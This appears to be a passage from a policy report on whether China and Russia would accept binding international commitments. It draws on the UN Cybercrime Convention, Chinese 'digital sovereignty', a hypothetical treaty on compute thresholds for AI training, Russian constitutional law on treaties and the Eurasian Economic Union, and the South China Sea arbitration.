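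China and Russia both signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime when it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. The United States did not, though the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network based in Geneva, reported that it had not ruled out signing later. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists 95 signatories as of 29 September 2026, including the EU and, since 25 September, India. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified the convention by then, and it needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. Konstantin Kosachev, deputy speaker of Russia's upper house, told TASS in April 2026 that he expected Russia to complete ratification by the end of the year. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Russia will ratify with reservations whose scope is not yet known.

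Article 5 of the convention, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), protects sovereignty by requiring parties to carry out their duties consistently with sovereign equality, territorial integrity and non-intervention. Nothing in the convention entitles a state to exercise jurisdiction in another's territory, or to perform functions there that the other state's law reserves to its own authorities. Russian police could ask Brazil for data stored on a server in São Paulo, for example, but the convention would not entitle them to collect it themselves.

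The clauses on later changes leave each party in control of its own obligations. Parties can propose amendments once the convention has been in force for five years. The conference of the parties must try for consensus, and may adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote if that fails. Even then, the amendment binds only the parties that ratify it. The same is true of protocols, the supplementary treaties that the conference can adopt once the convention has 60 parties. A party can withdraw from the convention with a year's notice.

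Article 63 of the UN Cybercrime Convention lets one party take another to arbitration and then, if they cannot agree on how to organise it, to the International Court of Justice. A state may opt out when it signs or ratifies, and all three states that have ratified opted out. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* concludes that a Russian opt-out would prevent other states from using the article to sue Russia over cyberattacks. China opted out of the matching clauses in the UN conventions against organised crime and corruption, so it will probably opt out here too.

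The UN Convention against Cybercrime appears to be the kind of treaty that both governments favour. It is open to every state, governments negotiated it at the UN, national authorities enforce it, and later changes need fresh consent. However, it is limited evidence of Chinese and Russian preferences, because the drafters took most of these clauses almost word for word from the organised crime and corruption conventions, which most Western states have also joined. Russia's original draft had the same article on sovereignty. The clauses show that China and Russia are comfortable with fresh consent, but not that either would refuse anything else, since no one appears to have pressed them to accept more here.

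Russia had asked for a treaty that also covered "extremism", "subversion" and discrediting the authorities, according to Meduza, but gave this up. Yelena Zinovieva, a professor at the Russian foreign ministry's university, complained to TASS that Western countries had cut the list of crimes significantly, though she also thought the treaty confirmed Russia's approach based on state sovereignty. Lawfare describes the treaty's adoption as a political success for Russia but finds that Russia has been much less successful in getting the substance it wanted from the UN. Russia still signed the treaty, which includes an article on human rights. It seems to have cared more about having a global treaty of this form than about getting everything it wanted in the text.

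The convention also provides for modest outside scrutiny. Each party must report to the conference on its laws, programmes and practices as the conference requires, and the conference may set up mechanisms to review how parties carry out their duties. By signing, China and Russia showed no objection in principle to reporting to a treaty body, although these reports cover what governments do rather than activity at particular sites.

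### From cyber sovereignty to digital sovereignty

China explicitly extended the doctrine to AI in July 2026, in a paper sent to the first plenary of the Global Mechanism. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) asks countries to respect each other's "digital sovereignty", which includes the right to choose their own path for developing AI and their own AI technologies, products and services, without being forced to take sides. The ministry's *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) presents digital sovereignty as a new principle, following that of cyber sovereignty. Sovereignty was already a principle of China's earlier AI governance plan, as Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* records.

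The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026) reports that, at a UN meeting on AI in Geneva, China's ambassador defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without coercion. Commercially, this would defend a developing country that wanted to buy Chinese models against American pressure not to. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026), Xin Yanyan, of a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, instead linked digital sovereignty to every nation's right to independent research, which is close to sovereign AI. She saw its practical value in dismantling "small yard, high fence" barriers, the American term for tight controls on selected technologies.

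The extension to AI is in tension with the older doctrine, under which foreign governments should leave a state's own networks alone. China now also asks them to keep supply chains open, although a government that restricts exports of AI chips is exercising authority over companies in its own territory. China could reply that it objects to using such controls for dominance, but it would then need a criterion other than sovereignty to distinguish legitimate controls from illegitimate ones.

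The position paper supports global standards, and a global system, for testing large models and assessing their risks. It also insists that neither private companies nor a small group of states should take over governance, and that no country should unilaterally impose rules on others. A testing system could require extensive access to models, but the paper does not say whether national authorities or an international body would do the testing.

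Russia has claimed domestic control most clearly over military AI. Vorontsov accepted that humans should control weapons that use AI, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of control. If Russia took the same approach to AI training, it could accept a limit and decide for itself how to enforce it.

### Reporting a training run, or admitting inspectors

Suppose China joined the treaty described earlier, which requires approval for training runs above 10^26 operations, and the treaty also required parties to report such runs and admit inspectors. Some years later, a Chinese company begins a run of 2 × 10^26 operations. The treaty's secretariat asks for a report and gives notice of an inspection. China accepted both duties when it joined, but its officials now object that the report and inspection would breach its cyber sovereignty.

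Most international lawyers would reject the objection, and they could cite China's own 2021 paper in support. The paper forbids a state to access another's infrastructure "without permission", but a state that has ratified a duty to admit inspectors has given permission. It also tells states to fulfil their obligations under international law while they enjoy the rights of sovereignty. The Permanent Court of International Justice rejected a similar argument in 1923, after Germany had refused to let the ship *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal, which a peace treaty had opened to all nations. The court held that a state does not give up its sovereignty by accepting a treaty limit, because the power to make such commitments is part of sovereignty.

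The reporting duty is even easier to reconcile with domestic control, because Chinese officials would collect the figures from the company under Chinese law and pass them on. No foreigner would enter the building or access the network.

A Chinese official could still argue that there was a breach, because supremacy means having the last word, and China does not have it if a foreign secretariat decides when to visit a Chinese data centre. On this view, a state can only permit particular acts, so China could not have given permission years earlier, before the company had planned the run. The official might add that the *Wimbledon* is a poor precedent for a country with China's history, since Germany had signed the peace treaty in defeat.

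An inspector who came to a data centre to measure one training run could also see or copy other customers' data, commercially valuable models and government work. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The treaty would not authorise similar spying by an inspector in China, which would breach sovereignty on almost any reading of the 2021 paper.

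The argument from supremacy is too broad. If advance permission never counted, every treaty governing conduct inside China would breach its sovereignty, including the cybercrime convention it has signed. The argument also contradicts the two governments' support, in their 2025 declaration, for a verification system for biological weapons. The argument about the limits of permission is much stronger. A state that agreed to report runs above 10^26 operations has not obviously agreed to give a secretariat the company's training data, and one that agreed to visits has not agreed to permanent sensors that transmit directly abroad. The outcome of a dispute over cyber sovereignty would therefore probably depend on how precisely the treaty described what the inspectors could do.

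## Russian law on supranational bodies

When Russia and an international body disagree about what Russia agreed to, Russian law gives the Russian Constitutional Court the final say on decisions that would take effect inside Russia. But Russian law also lets the state hand powers to international organisations, as it has done in the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union and common market that Russia formed with other former Soviet states.

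### Where treaties rank

The Russian constitution dates from 1993, and voters approved a large set of amendments in 2020. The Venice Commission's *The Constitution of the Russian Federation* (2021) contains the Constitutional Court's English translation. The Commission is a group of constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe, Europe's main human rights organisation.

Article 15 of the Russian constitution ranks treaties above ordinary statutes but below the constitution. Its first paragraph gives the constitution supreme legal force. Its fourth makes Russia's treaties part of the Russian legal system and provides that the treaty rule applies where a treaty and a statute differ. *International Treaties in the Russian Legal System* notes that, under Russia's law on treaties, provisions of an officially published treaty apply directly if they need no domestic act to carry them out,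 and the others take effect through such an act. A limit on AI training would probably require a domestic act, because some Russian authority would need the power to stop an unapproved run.

Article 15 is hard to change because it belongs to the constitution's first chapter, which parliament cannot amend by itself. Article 16 forbids later chapters to conflict with the first. The 2020 amendments therefore kept the priority of treaties over statutes and changed other articles.

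Article 79 of the Russian constitution allows Russia to join "interstate associations" and transfer some of its powers to them by treaty. It has always required that such transfers not restrict human and civil rights or conflict with the basic principles of the constitutional order. Those principles include the supremacy of the constitution and federal laws throughout Russian territory, so a lawyer could argue that almost any transfer of real power conflicts with them. But the article does not limit transfers to organisations that decide by consensus or in which Russia has a veto.

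### Consent once, by federal law

Russia's rules on joining supranational bodies are in the 1995 federal law on international treaties, *О международных договорах Российской Федерации*. Article 15 lists the treaties that Russia must ratify, including those that require changes to federal laws, those on disarmament and arms control, and those on joining an international organisation if they transfer some of Russia's powers to it or make its organs' decisions legally binding on Russia. To ratify a treaty, the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passes a federal law, the upper house considers it and the president signs it.

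Article 15 in effect provides for advance consent to the decisions of organisations that can bind Russia. Parliament approves the treaty, including the power of its organs to make binding decisions, and nothing in the article requires parliament to ratify each later decision. For the hypothetical treaty with a threshold of 10^26 operations, the Duma would vote on ratification but not on the conference's later decision to lower the threshold to 10^25. It might have to amend a Russian statute that contained the old figure. If it refused, Russia would be in breach of the treaty, but the new threshold would still bind Russia internationally.

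Russia's Constitutional Court can rule on a treaty only before it enters into force, and the same limit generally applies to the law that ratifies it. The reason, according to *Russian Constitutional Court decision* (2015), an English text on a law blog, is that a later review would call into question Russia's compliance with obligations it had voluntarily assumed. In 2012, Duma deputies challenged Russia's accession to the World Trade Organization (WTO) before it took effect, partly because of the WTO's compulsory dispute settlement. The court found no conflict with the constitution, and Russia joined. The court also approved the treaties by which Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and four more Ukrainian regions in 2022, so its review has not been much of an obstacle to treaties the Kremlin wanted.

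Russia sometimes applies a treaty provisionally before ratifying it. According to an account of Russian practice published by the United Nations, the government or the president decides on this separately if the treaty does not provide for it, and the 1995 law limits provisional application where consent to the treaty requires a federal law. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators in The Hague relied on that provisional application to award more than 50 billion dollars to the former majority shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the Russian state had broken up over tax claims.

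The Constitutional Court responded in December 2020 that the government could not have accepted arbitration of this kind without parliament's approval. But the Dutch courts concluded that Russia had consented, and in October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge to the award. An AI treaty that governments began to apply before ratifying it could lead to the same dispute.

### The court's ruling of 2015

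When Russia ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in 1998, it accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg and promised to carry out the court's final judgments against it. In 2015, 93 Duma deputies asked the Constitutional Court whether Russia had to carry out a judgment that conflicted with the Russian constitution.

In ruling 21-P of 14 July 2015, Russia's Constitutional Court upheld the European Convention on Human Rights and the law that ratified it, but distinguished the convention from the Strasbourg judges' interpretation of it. The court reasoned that the Vienna Convention requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith and according to the ordinary meaning of its words. If the Strasbourg judges gave a term some other meaning, or one contrary to the treaty's purpose, their judgment would go beyond the obligations Russia had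 voluntarily accepted, and Russia could decline to carry it out. The court added that Russia could not have meant to ratify something contrary to its own constitution. It described refusal as an exception, allowed only when Russia had no other way to avoid breaching fundamental constitutional principles.

The Constitutional Court's argument is about consent, and it addresses a real difficulty that Helfer also raised, which is that judges' expansive readings can change the original bargain. But the European Convention on Human Rights gives the Strasbourg court jurisdiction over the convention's interpretation, so by joining, Russia accepted that the court would sometimes read it in ways the government disliked. The Constitutional Court also cited the Vienna Convention's exception for consent that broke domestic rules on concluding treaties. That exception fits poorly because it concerns a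 state's power to make the treaty, and nobody doubted that Russia had ratified the European convention properly.

The Russian court could point to foreign examples of a final constitutional check on international decisions. Germany's constitutional court held in 2004 that German courts must take account of Strasbourg judgments but need not follow them where this would violate basic constitutional principles. In 2014 Italy's constitutional court barred Italian courts from applying part of an International Court of Justice judgment on Germany's immunity.

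Parliament then passed a law setting out a procedure for applying the ruling. DW's *Russia signs law trumping rights court* (2015) reported that the law enabled the Constitutional Court to overturn Strasbourg decisions it found unconstitutional, and connected the timing to a 2014 judgment ordering Russia to pay Yukos shareholders about 1.9 billion euros. That judgment was separate from the award in The Hague. Valery Zorkin, the Constitutional Court's chairman, denied that Russia was turning its back on Europe, according to DW's *Russia to ignore international courts* (2015).

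### Prisoners' votes and Yukos

The Ministry of Justice twice asked the Constitutional Court to use the new power. The 2016 case concerned Sergei Anchugov and Vladimir Gladkov, who were serving long sentences for murder and had complained that they could not vote. In 2013 the Strasbourg court had found that Russia's automatic ban on voting by all convicted prisoners was disproportionate. Complying was difficult for Russia because the ban is in Article 32 of the constitution, which belongs to a chapter that parliament cannot amend.

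The Constitutional Court ruled in April 2016 that Russia could not carry out the judgment by lifting its ban on prisoners voting. It reasoned that the ban already existed when Russia joined the convention and the other members had not objected, so Russia could not have accepted a duty to abolish it. As a partial remedy, the court suggested that parliament could reclassify some lighter forms of detention so that people serving them no longer counted as prisoners under the ban. In 2017 Russia began to use a sentence of community work, under which offenders live in special centres and keep the vote. In 2019 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance with Strasbourg judgments, accepted this and closed the case.

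The Yukos ruling of January 2017 was harsher. The Constitutional Court held that Russia could not pay the 1.9 billion euros, because the company had evaded taxes on a huge scale and paying its shareholders from the state budget would violate the constitutional principles of equality and justice. The court said the government could still make a goodwill payment to innocent shareholders from any company assets found later.

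No article of the constitution forbids compensating shareholders in the way that Article 32 forbids prisoners to vote. The Constitutional Court's judges derived the conflict from general principles, which they could do with almost any expensive ruling. They were also hardly neutral, because they were deciding whether to enforce a judgment that criticised their own court. The Strasbourg court had found that a 2005 Constitutional Court ruling contributed to the violation by retroactively changing the time limit for tax penalties.

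By the end of 2017, the European Court of Human Rights had delivered more than 2,000 judgments against Russia, and Russia had refused to carry out only two. It usually paid the compensation in the others but was much slower to change the laws and practices that had caused the violations.

### The amendments of 2020

In January 2020 Vladimir Putin proposed constitutional amendments to parliament. *The Legal Positions of the Constitutional Court of the Russian Federation* quotes his view that treaties and the decisions of international bodies could be valid in Russia only if they did not restrict the rights and freedoms of its people. According to ASIL's summary, the draft barred the execution of interstate bodies' decisions that contradict the constitution and gave the Constitutional Court the power to decide such questions. It also changed the court, including by letting the upper house dismiss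 its judges.

A 2020 amendment to Article 79 of the Russian constitution bars Russia from executing international bodies' decisions that rest on an interpretation of its treaties contrary to the constitution. As before, the article allows Russia to transfer some of its powers to interstate associations if the transfer does not restrict human and civil rights or contradict the foundations of the constitutional order.

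Article 125 now lets the Constitutional Court decide whether Russia can execute decisions by interstate bodies, as well as decisions by foreign or international courts and arbitrators that impose obligations on Russia. For interstate bodies, the test is whether the decision relies on an interpretation of a treaty that contradicts the constitution. For courts and arbitrators, the test is whether the decision contradicts "the basis of public order", which is vaguer and covers awards such as the one in The Hague. A new article, 79.1, commits Russia to measures against intervention in states' internal affairs, which puts the principle of non-interference into the constitution.

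The change in scope probably matters most for a future AI treaty. Riddle, an online journal on Russian affairs, notes that the 2015 law covered only interstate bodies "for the protection of human rights and freedoms", while the amendments cover interstate bodies in general. If a conference of the parties lowered a training threshold, its decision would fall under the present Article 125 but would not have fallen under the 2015 law.

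The president also gained influence over the judges who apply these tests. He still nominates the court's members, and the amended Article 83 lets him ask the upper house to remove one who has tarnished "the honour and dignity of judge". The amendments also cut the court from 19 judges to 11. The German and Italian constitutional courts can surprise their governments, but it is hard to imagine the Russian court blocking an international decision that the president wanted to carry out, or enforcing one that he had publicly rejected.

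In June 2020, the Venice Commission asked for the deletion of the new sentence in Article 79. According to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe experts call for deletion of amendment*, the Commission argued that Russia accepted the Strasbourg court's jurisdiction when it ratified the convention, and is therefore "not free to execute or not to execute" a judgment. This is surely right under international law, since domestic law is no excuse for breaking a treaty.

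The Constitutional Court's new power to block a decision differs from an opt-out, which would free Russia from the change. If the Court blocks a decision, Russia still owes the duty to the other parties and is in breach until it performs it. The constitution also sets no deadline for using the power, which makes it less predictable for the other parties than an opt-out.

News reports often overstated the constitutional amendments. The headline of JURIST's *Putin signs law giving Russian legislation precedence over international treaties* (2020), a report on a law that followed the amendments in December 2020, goes further than the constitution does. Under Article 15, which voters did not change, a treaty still prevails over an ordinary Russian statute. Russia can set aside the treaty or a decision under it only if there is a conflict with the constitution.

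### Leaving Strasbourg, and the law of December 2025

The Council of Europe expelled Russia on 16 March 2022, three weeks after the invasion of Ukraine and a day after Russia announced that it was leaving. Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights six months later, when more than 17,000 applications against it were pending. The Strasbourg court still hears cases about events before that date, but a Russian law of June 2022 bars the execution of any judgment that became final after 15 March 2022, whether or not it conflicts with the constitution. Russia thus moved from reviewing particular judgments to rejecting all new ones, including those on matters over which it had accepted the court's jurisdiction.

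In September 2025 Russia also left the European convention against torture, which allows an international committee to visit prisons and police cells. The government complained that the Council of Europe had blocked the election of a Russian member to the committee. It may have had other reasons to end the visits, but it evidently thought the most presentable was that it should not have to admit inspectors from a committee on which it no longer had a member.

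On 29 December 2025, Putin signed a further law, which covers criminal cases. The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Law Allowing Russia to Ignore Criminal Rulings* (2025) called it an amendment to the constitution, but according to Free Malaysia Today's *Russia bans enforcement of foreign court rulings* (2025) it amends the law on the judicial system. Under the law, Russia will not enforce the rulings of foreign courts that exercise criminal jurisdiction on behalf of other states without Russia's participation. It also will not enforce the rulings of international courts unless their jurisdiction rests on a treaty with Russia or on a Security Council resolution. Ada Derana's *President Putin bans enforcement of foreign court decisions in Russia* (2025) specifies that the resolution must be under Chapter VII.

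Russia's motive for its December 2025 law on ignoring foreign criminal courts is fairly clear. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Putin's arrest in March 2023, and in June 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to set up a special tribunal for the war. Reuters' *Putin amends law to let Russia ignore foreign criminal courts* (2025) interprets the law as a response to such initiatives. In 2026 Russia went further with a law that expands the Kremlin's power to use force to defend Russians abroad. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *New Law Gives Kremlin Expanded Power to Use Force to Defend Russians* links the two laws and describes the earlier one as allowing Moscow to ignore international charges "at its discretion".

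The text of the December law is narrower than that description, whatever Russia does in practice. It exempts courts that Russia has accepted by treaty and courts that the Security Council sets up with Russia's vote or abstention, which closely matches the consent doctrine. Russia never ratified the statute of the International Criminal Court and is not a party to the special tribunal, so on its own theory neither has any authority over it. The law adds little to the general rule that a treaty does not bind outsiders. The constitutional test of 2020 is more troublesome for other governments because it also applies to bodies that Russia has joined.

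### The Eurasian Economic Union

Russia's promotion of the Eurasian Economic Union suggests that it does not object to all supranational power. In an October 2011 article in *Izvestia*, Putin proposed "a powerful supranational association" that could become one of the poles of the modern world. The Union's founding treaty was signed in May 2014 and entered into force on 1 January 2015. Its members are Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Russia. Kazakhstan, not Russia, did most to keep politics out of the treaty and confine the Union to economic matters.

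The Eurasian Economic Union has four decision-making organs. The lower two form the Eurasian Economic Commission, the Union's permanent regulator in Moscow, which handles matters such as customs tariffs and product standards.

| Organ | Members | How it decides | Effect inside the member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Council | The five national leaders (four presidents and Armenia's prime minister) | Consensus | Members carry out decisions under their own law |
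| Intergovernmental Council | The heads of government | Consensus | Members carry out decisions under their own law |
| Council of the Commission | One deputy head of government from each state | Consensus | Decisions apply directly |
| Board of the Commission | Ten officials, two from each state | Two-thirds majority, or consensus on matters that the Supreme Council lists as sensitive | Decisions apply directly |

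In the Eurasian Economic Union, only the Board of the Eurasian Economic Commission can outvote a member state. The Board has two officials from each of the five states, who serve four-year terms and may not take instructions from their governments. A two-thirds majority is seven of the ten votes, so the other states' officials can adopt a decision over the objections of both Russians. To block one, the Russians need two more votes. Once the Commission has published a decision and the waiting period has passed, it applies in Russia without ratification or an implementing law. The Russian parliament consented to these majority decisions once, in advance, when it ratified the Union treaty in 2014.

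An outvoted government has 15 days from a Board decision's publication to propose that the Commission cancel or amend it, and the Council then has ten days to consider the proposal. If the government is still dissatisfied, its head can take the matter to the Intergovernmental Council or the Supreme Council, and the decision does not take effect while they consider it. These bodies also work by consensus, so in theory another member could refuse to cancel the decision. In practice, an appeal moves the matter from a vote among officials to a negotiation between prime ministers or presidents, where Russia's size counts for much more.

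Russia accounts for more than four-fifths of the Eurasian Economic Union's output and pays about 85 per cent of its budget, and the treaty allocates most staff posts according to members' budget contributions. Russia's formal voting power has nevertheless fallen. It held 57 per cent of the votes on the commission of the Union's predecessor, a customs union with Belarus and Kazakhstan. It accepted equal votes when the present Commission replaced that one in 2012, presumably because its partners would not otherwise have transferred more powers.

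### How far the Union's decisions reach

A commercial court asked Russia's Constitutional Court whether a customs union rule that narrowed an exemption from import duties could apply to goods that a company had imported earlier. In order 417-O of 3 March 2015, the Constitutional Court declined to hear the case in full but said that Russian courts should not apply a Eurasian Economic Union rule retroactively to an importer's disadvantage, because Article 79 of the Constitution does not allow a transfer of powers to restrict constitutional rights.

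Order 417-O came four months before ruling 21-P and concerned an organisation that Russia had promoted, so the constitutional check is not used only against Western institutions. The check protected a company from the Russian customs service in that order, but in the Yukos case it protected the Russian treasury from shareholders.

The Union's court in Minsk, which has two judges from each member state, is weak by design. Under its statute, its decisions cannot change the Union's rules or a member's legislation, and if a member does not comply, the other side can only take the matter to the Supreme Council, which decides by consensus. Unlike the European Commission, the Union's Commission cannot sue a member for breaking the treaty. Russian scholars have harshly criticised such institutions. Tolstykh and Kudinov (2021), in *Russia and International Law in 2000–2020*, call the post-Soviet international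 courts politicised and say they have made no serious contribution to the law of integration.

The court has nevertheless gone against Russian practice at least once. In December 2018, at the Commission's request, it issued an advisory opinion that members could not limit the number of professional athletes from other member states. Russian sports authorities had counted players from countries such as Armenia and Kazakhstan towards their quotas for foreigners, and Russian football later stopped doing so. Russia therefore followed the opinion without a binding order, but the issue was hardly a vital interest.

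The Moscow Times' *Kyrgyzstan Sues Russia at Eurasian Court Over Migrant Families Health Insurance* (2026) reported on a case that reached the Eurasian Economic Union's court in January 2026. Kyrgyzstan complained that Russia was refusing free medical insurance to the families of Kyrgyz migrant workers, in breach of the social security provisions in the Union's treaty. According to The Times of Central Asia, Russia insisted on its sovereign right to decide who qualifies for its social programmes. The newspaper expected a ruling for Kyrgyzstan to show that the Union's labour provisions had legal force.

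The EAEU Court sided with Russia. Fergana's *EAEU Court Clarifies That Russia Is Not Obliged to Provide Health Insurance* describes the court's answer as an advisory opinion. The court found that the treaty treats social security and medical care as separate matters. The treaty guarantees emergency care to migrants' families, but the design of insurance schemes remains "the sovereign right" of each member. This may well be the correct reading, and it means that Russia did not have to choose between following the court and protecting its budget.

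Russia has acted alone when the Union's other members did not share its aims. When it banned most Western food imports in August 2014, Belarus and Kazakhstan declined to follow, which led to years of disputes over Western food entering Russia through Belarus. A member can also leave the Union with twelve months' notice.

### Rejection in principle, or acceptance on conditions

This record can be read to mean that Russia rejects supranational power in principle. The 2020 constitutional amendments, the 2022 law on Strasbourg judgments and Russia's refusal to take part in law-of-the-sea arbitration support this reading. On this view, the Eurasian Economic Union is supranational only in name, since Russia dominates it and Russia's Constitutional Court can block the Union's decisions.

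If Russia objected in principle to binding international decisions, it would be expected to have repealed the first sentence of Article 79, but the 2020 amendments kept it. The treaties law also still provides for organisations whose decisions bind Russia. The constitutional check on such decisions does not prove an objection in principle either, because Germany has a similar check and belongs to the European Union, whose majority votes regularly bind it.

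The other reading is that Russia accepts the binding power of international bodies where it has the most weight and a way to appeal. This fits the Eurasian Economic Union, where the Supreme Council sits above the Board, and the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. It also fits Russia's break with the European Court of Human Rights, where it had one judge among more than forty and no political body could overturn a judgment.

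Russia evidently did not need a dominant position to accept binding rulings on trade. It joined the WTO in 2012 as one of more than 150 members, with no special weight, and accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the organization's dispute panels. In 2017 it lost a case that the European Union had brought over its ban on European pork. Russia told the WTO that it had complied, although its separate food embargo of 2014 still kept most European pork out. It accepted binding rulings perhaps because membership was valuable and it could tolerate losing a case. The stakes of a decision therefore matter at least as much as Russia's share of the votes.

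Russian law is better read as accepting supranational bodies on conditions, but the Eurasian Economic Union is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The Union's majority votes concern matters such as tariffs and product rules, and Russia has not had to obey an important decision there that it strongly opposed. An AI body would deal with matters closer to national security, where Russia has been much less willing to defer. In a WTO case over its limits on Ukrainian transit trade, Russia argued that the panel had no authority to review a state's judgement of its own security interests. The panel ruled in 2019 that it had that authority, but found Russia's measures justified.

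## China's rejection of the South China Sea award

Like Russia, China has accepted compulsory jurisdiction in advance, which it did by joining the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996. The Philippines took China to arbitration under the convention in 2013, and in 2016 the arbitrators rejected most of China's legal claims in the South China Sea. China declared the award void. Critics treat the rejection as proof that China's advance consent is worth little, while China maintains that it never consented to a case of this kind.

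### What China accepted

The convention gives a coastal state a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles and an exclusive economic zone of up to 200, in which it alone may exploit the fish, oil and gas. An island normally generates both zones. A rock that cannot sustain human habitation or an economic life of its own generates only a territorial sea. A low-tide elevation, which is under water at high tide, generates neither. These categories matter in the South China Sea because several governments claim the Spratly Islands, a group of reefs and tiny islands in the south of the sea.

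Part XV of the convention sets out compulsory procedures for disputes. States can choose among several courts and tribunals in advance. If they have not chosen, as China and the Philippines had not, the dispute goes to a tribunal of five arbitrators under Annex VII.

During the negotiations, Chinese delegates wanted to put these compulsory procedures in a separate protocol that states could decline. They failed, and a state that joins the convention cannot exempt itself from the system as a whole. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (1996), which legislates between the annual sessions of China's parliament, approved the convention on 15 May 1996, and China ratified it on 7 June.

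Article 298 lets a state make a declaration excluding certain subjects from the convention's compulsory procedures, including disputes over sea boundaries, historic bays or titles, military activities and some kinds of law enforcement. On 25 August 2006 China excluded every subject that the article allows, but the procedures continued to apply to it in other disputes. Britain, France and Russia have made similar declarations.

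### From the claim to the award

The Philippines began the arbitration on 22 January 2013, months after Chinese ships had taken control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef west of the Philippine island of Luzon. Several of its 15 claims, or "submissions", concerned the "nine-dash line", which Chinese maps draw around most of the South China Sea and within which China claims historic rights. Others concerned the status of particular reefs and the conduct of Chinese ships, fishermen and construction crews.

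China returned the Philippine notice of arbitration, wrote on 1 August 2013 that it did not accept the proceedings, and declined to appoint an arbitrator. The Philippines chose one of the five arbitrators, and the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a Japanese judge, appointed the other four, as Annex VII provides. Chinese officials later cited his nationality as a reason to distrust the arbitral tribunal. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague served only as the registry, although newspapers often attribute the award to it.

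On 7 December 2014, shortly before its written defence was due, China published a position paper on jurisdiction. China said the paper did not count as participation in the arbitration, but the tribunal treated it as an objection to its jurisdiction and held a separate hearing on that question in July 2015. Under Annex VII, a tribunal may proceed without one party, but it must satisfy itself that it has jurisdiction and that the claims are well founded.

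In its unanimous award of 29 October 2015, the tribunal found that it had jurisdiction over seven of the Philippines' 15 claims. It postponed its decision on seven others, because its jurisdiction over them depended on facts it had not yet examined, and told the Philippines to narrow the remaining claim.

In its final award, also unanimous, the tribunal held that the convention had superseded any historic rights China might have had beyond the zones it allows, so claims to resources based on the nine-dash line had no legal effect (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The South China Sea Arbitration*, 2016). It found that no feature in the Spratly Islands qualified for an exclusive economic zone. It also found that two of the disputed features, Mischief Reef and Second Thomas Shoal, were low-tide elevations within the Philippines' zone.

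The tribunal found that China had violated Philippine rights by interfering with oil exploration and fishing, and by building an artificial island on Mischief Reef without permission. It also found that China had unlawfully kept Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal, where Chinese ships had created a serious risk of collision, and that China's construction on seven reefs had done irreparable harm to the coral. The tribunal held that China's continued construction during the proceedings had aggravated the dispute and destroyed evidence of the reefs' natural condition.

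The tribunal did not decide who owns any island. It also declined to rule on the standoff at Second Thomas Shoal, where Philippine marines live on a grounded ship surrounded by Chinese vessels, because China's 2006 declaration had excluded disputes over military activities from arbitration. The declaration might also have covered China's island-building if China had called the work military, but Chinese officials had insisted that its main purpose was civilian.

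### China's argument and the tribunal's answers

China's argument has hardly changed since 2014. China says the case is essentially about sovereignty over islands, which the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not cover. It argues that even if the case did concern the convention, it would be an integral part of drawing a sea boundary, a subject China excluded from compulsory arbitration in 2006. China also says that it and the Philippines had agreed to settle their disputes by negotiation. It concludes that the Philippines abused the procedure, that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, and that the award does not bind China.

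The tribunal accepted that China and the Philippines had a dispute over territory but found that the Philippines had not submitted that dispute. Ownership does not affect whether a reef is too small to generate an exclusive economic zone, so the arbitrators could classify a reef without deciding who owned it. They said their decision would neither strengthen nor weaken either side's claims to land.

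This reasoning is more convincing for some findings than for others. The tribunal held that no state can acquire sovereignty over a low-tide elevation such as Mischief Reef, which is hard to distinguish in practice from ruling against China's claim to own it. The tribunal reasoned that such features are not land territory. Hong (2026), who directs the Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS), a research institute in Washington, argues in *South China Sea Arbitration at 10* that it is difficult to interpret the convention without prejudging ownership in disputes so closely tied to territory.

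Other tribunals have accepted objections of this kind. In 2015 arbitrators declined to decide whether Britain was the coastal state around the Chagos Islands, because the question was really about sovereignty, and in 2020 another tribunal declined claims by Ukraine that depended on who owned Crimea. China's objection was serious, and China might have narrowed the case further by appearing before the tribunal to argue it.

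The tribunal held that a boundary is needed only where two states' zones overlap. Whether a state has a zone at all is an earlier question, which can arise even where no other state has a competing claim. According to Beijing Review (2014), China argued that the Philippines had asked for decisions on the main steps in drawing a boundary, so granting them would be a "de facto maritime delimitation".

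The tribunal had jurisdiction over several of the claims only because it found that no Spratly feature generated an exclusive economic zone, one of its most controversial findings. Had it found that even one feature near Mischief Reef did, China might have had an overlapping zone, and the tribunal would have lacked jurisdiction over those claims. Itu Aba, the largest natural island in the group, has fresh water and a Taiwanese garrison, but the tribunal held that it was legally a rock because it could not, in its natural condition, sustain a stable community or an economic life of its own. Many governments claim large zones around islands no better able to do so. China fairly points out that these governments have not given up those zones, but this bears on whether the tribunal interpreted the convention correctly, not on whether it had jurisdiction.

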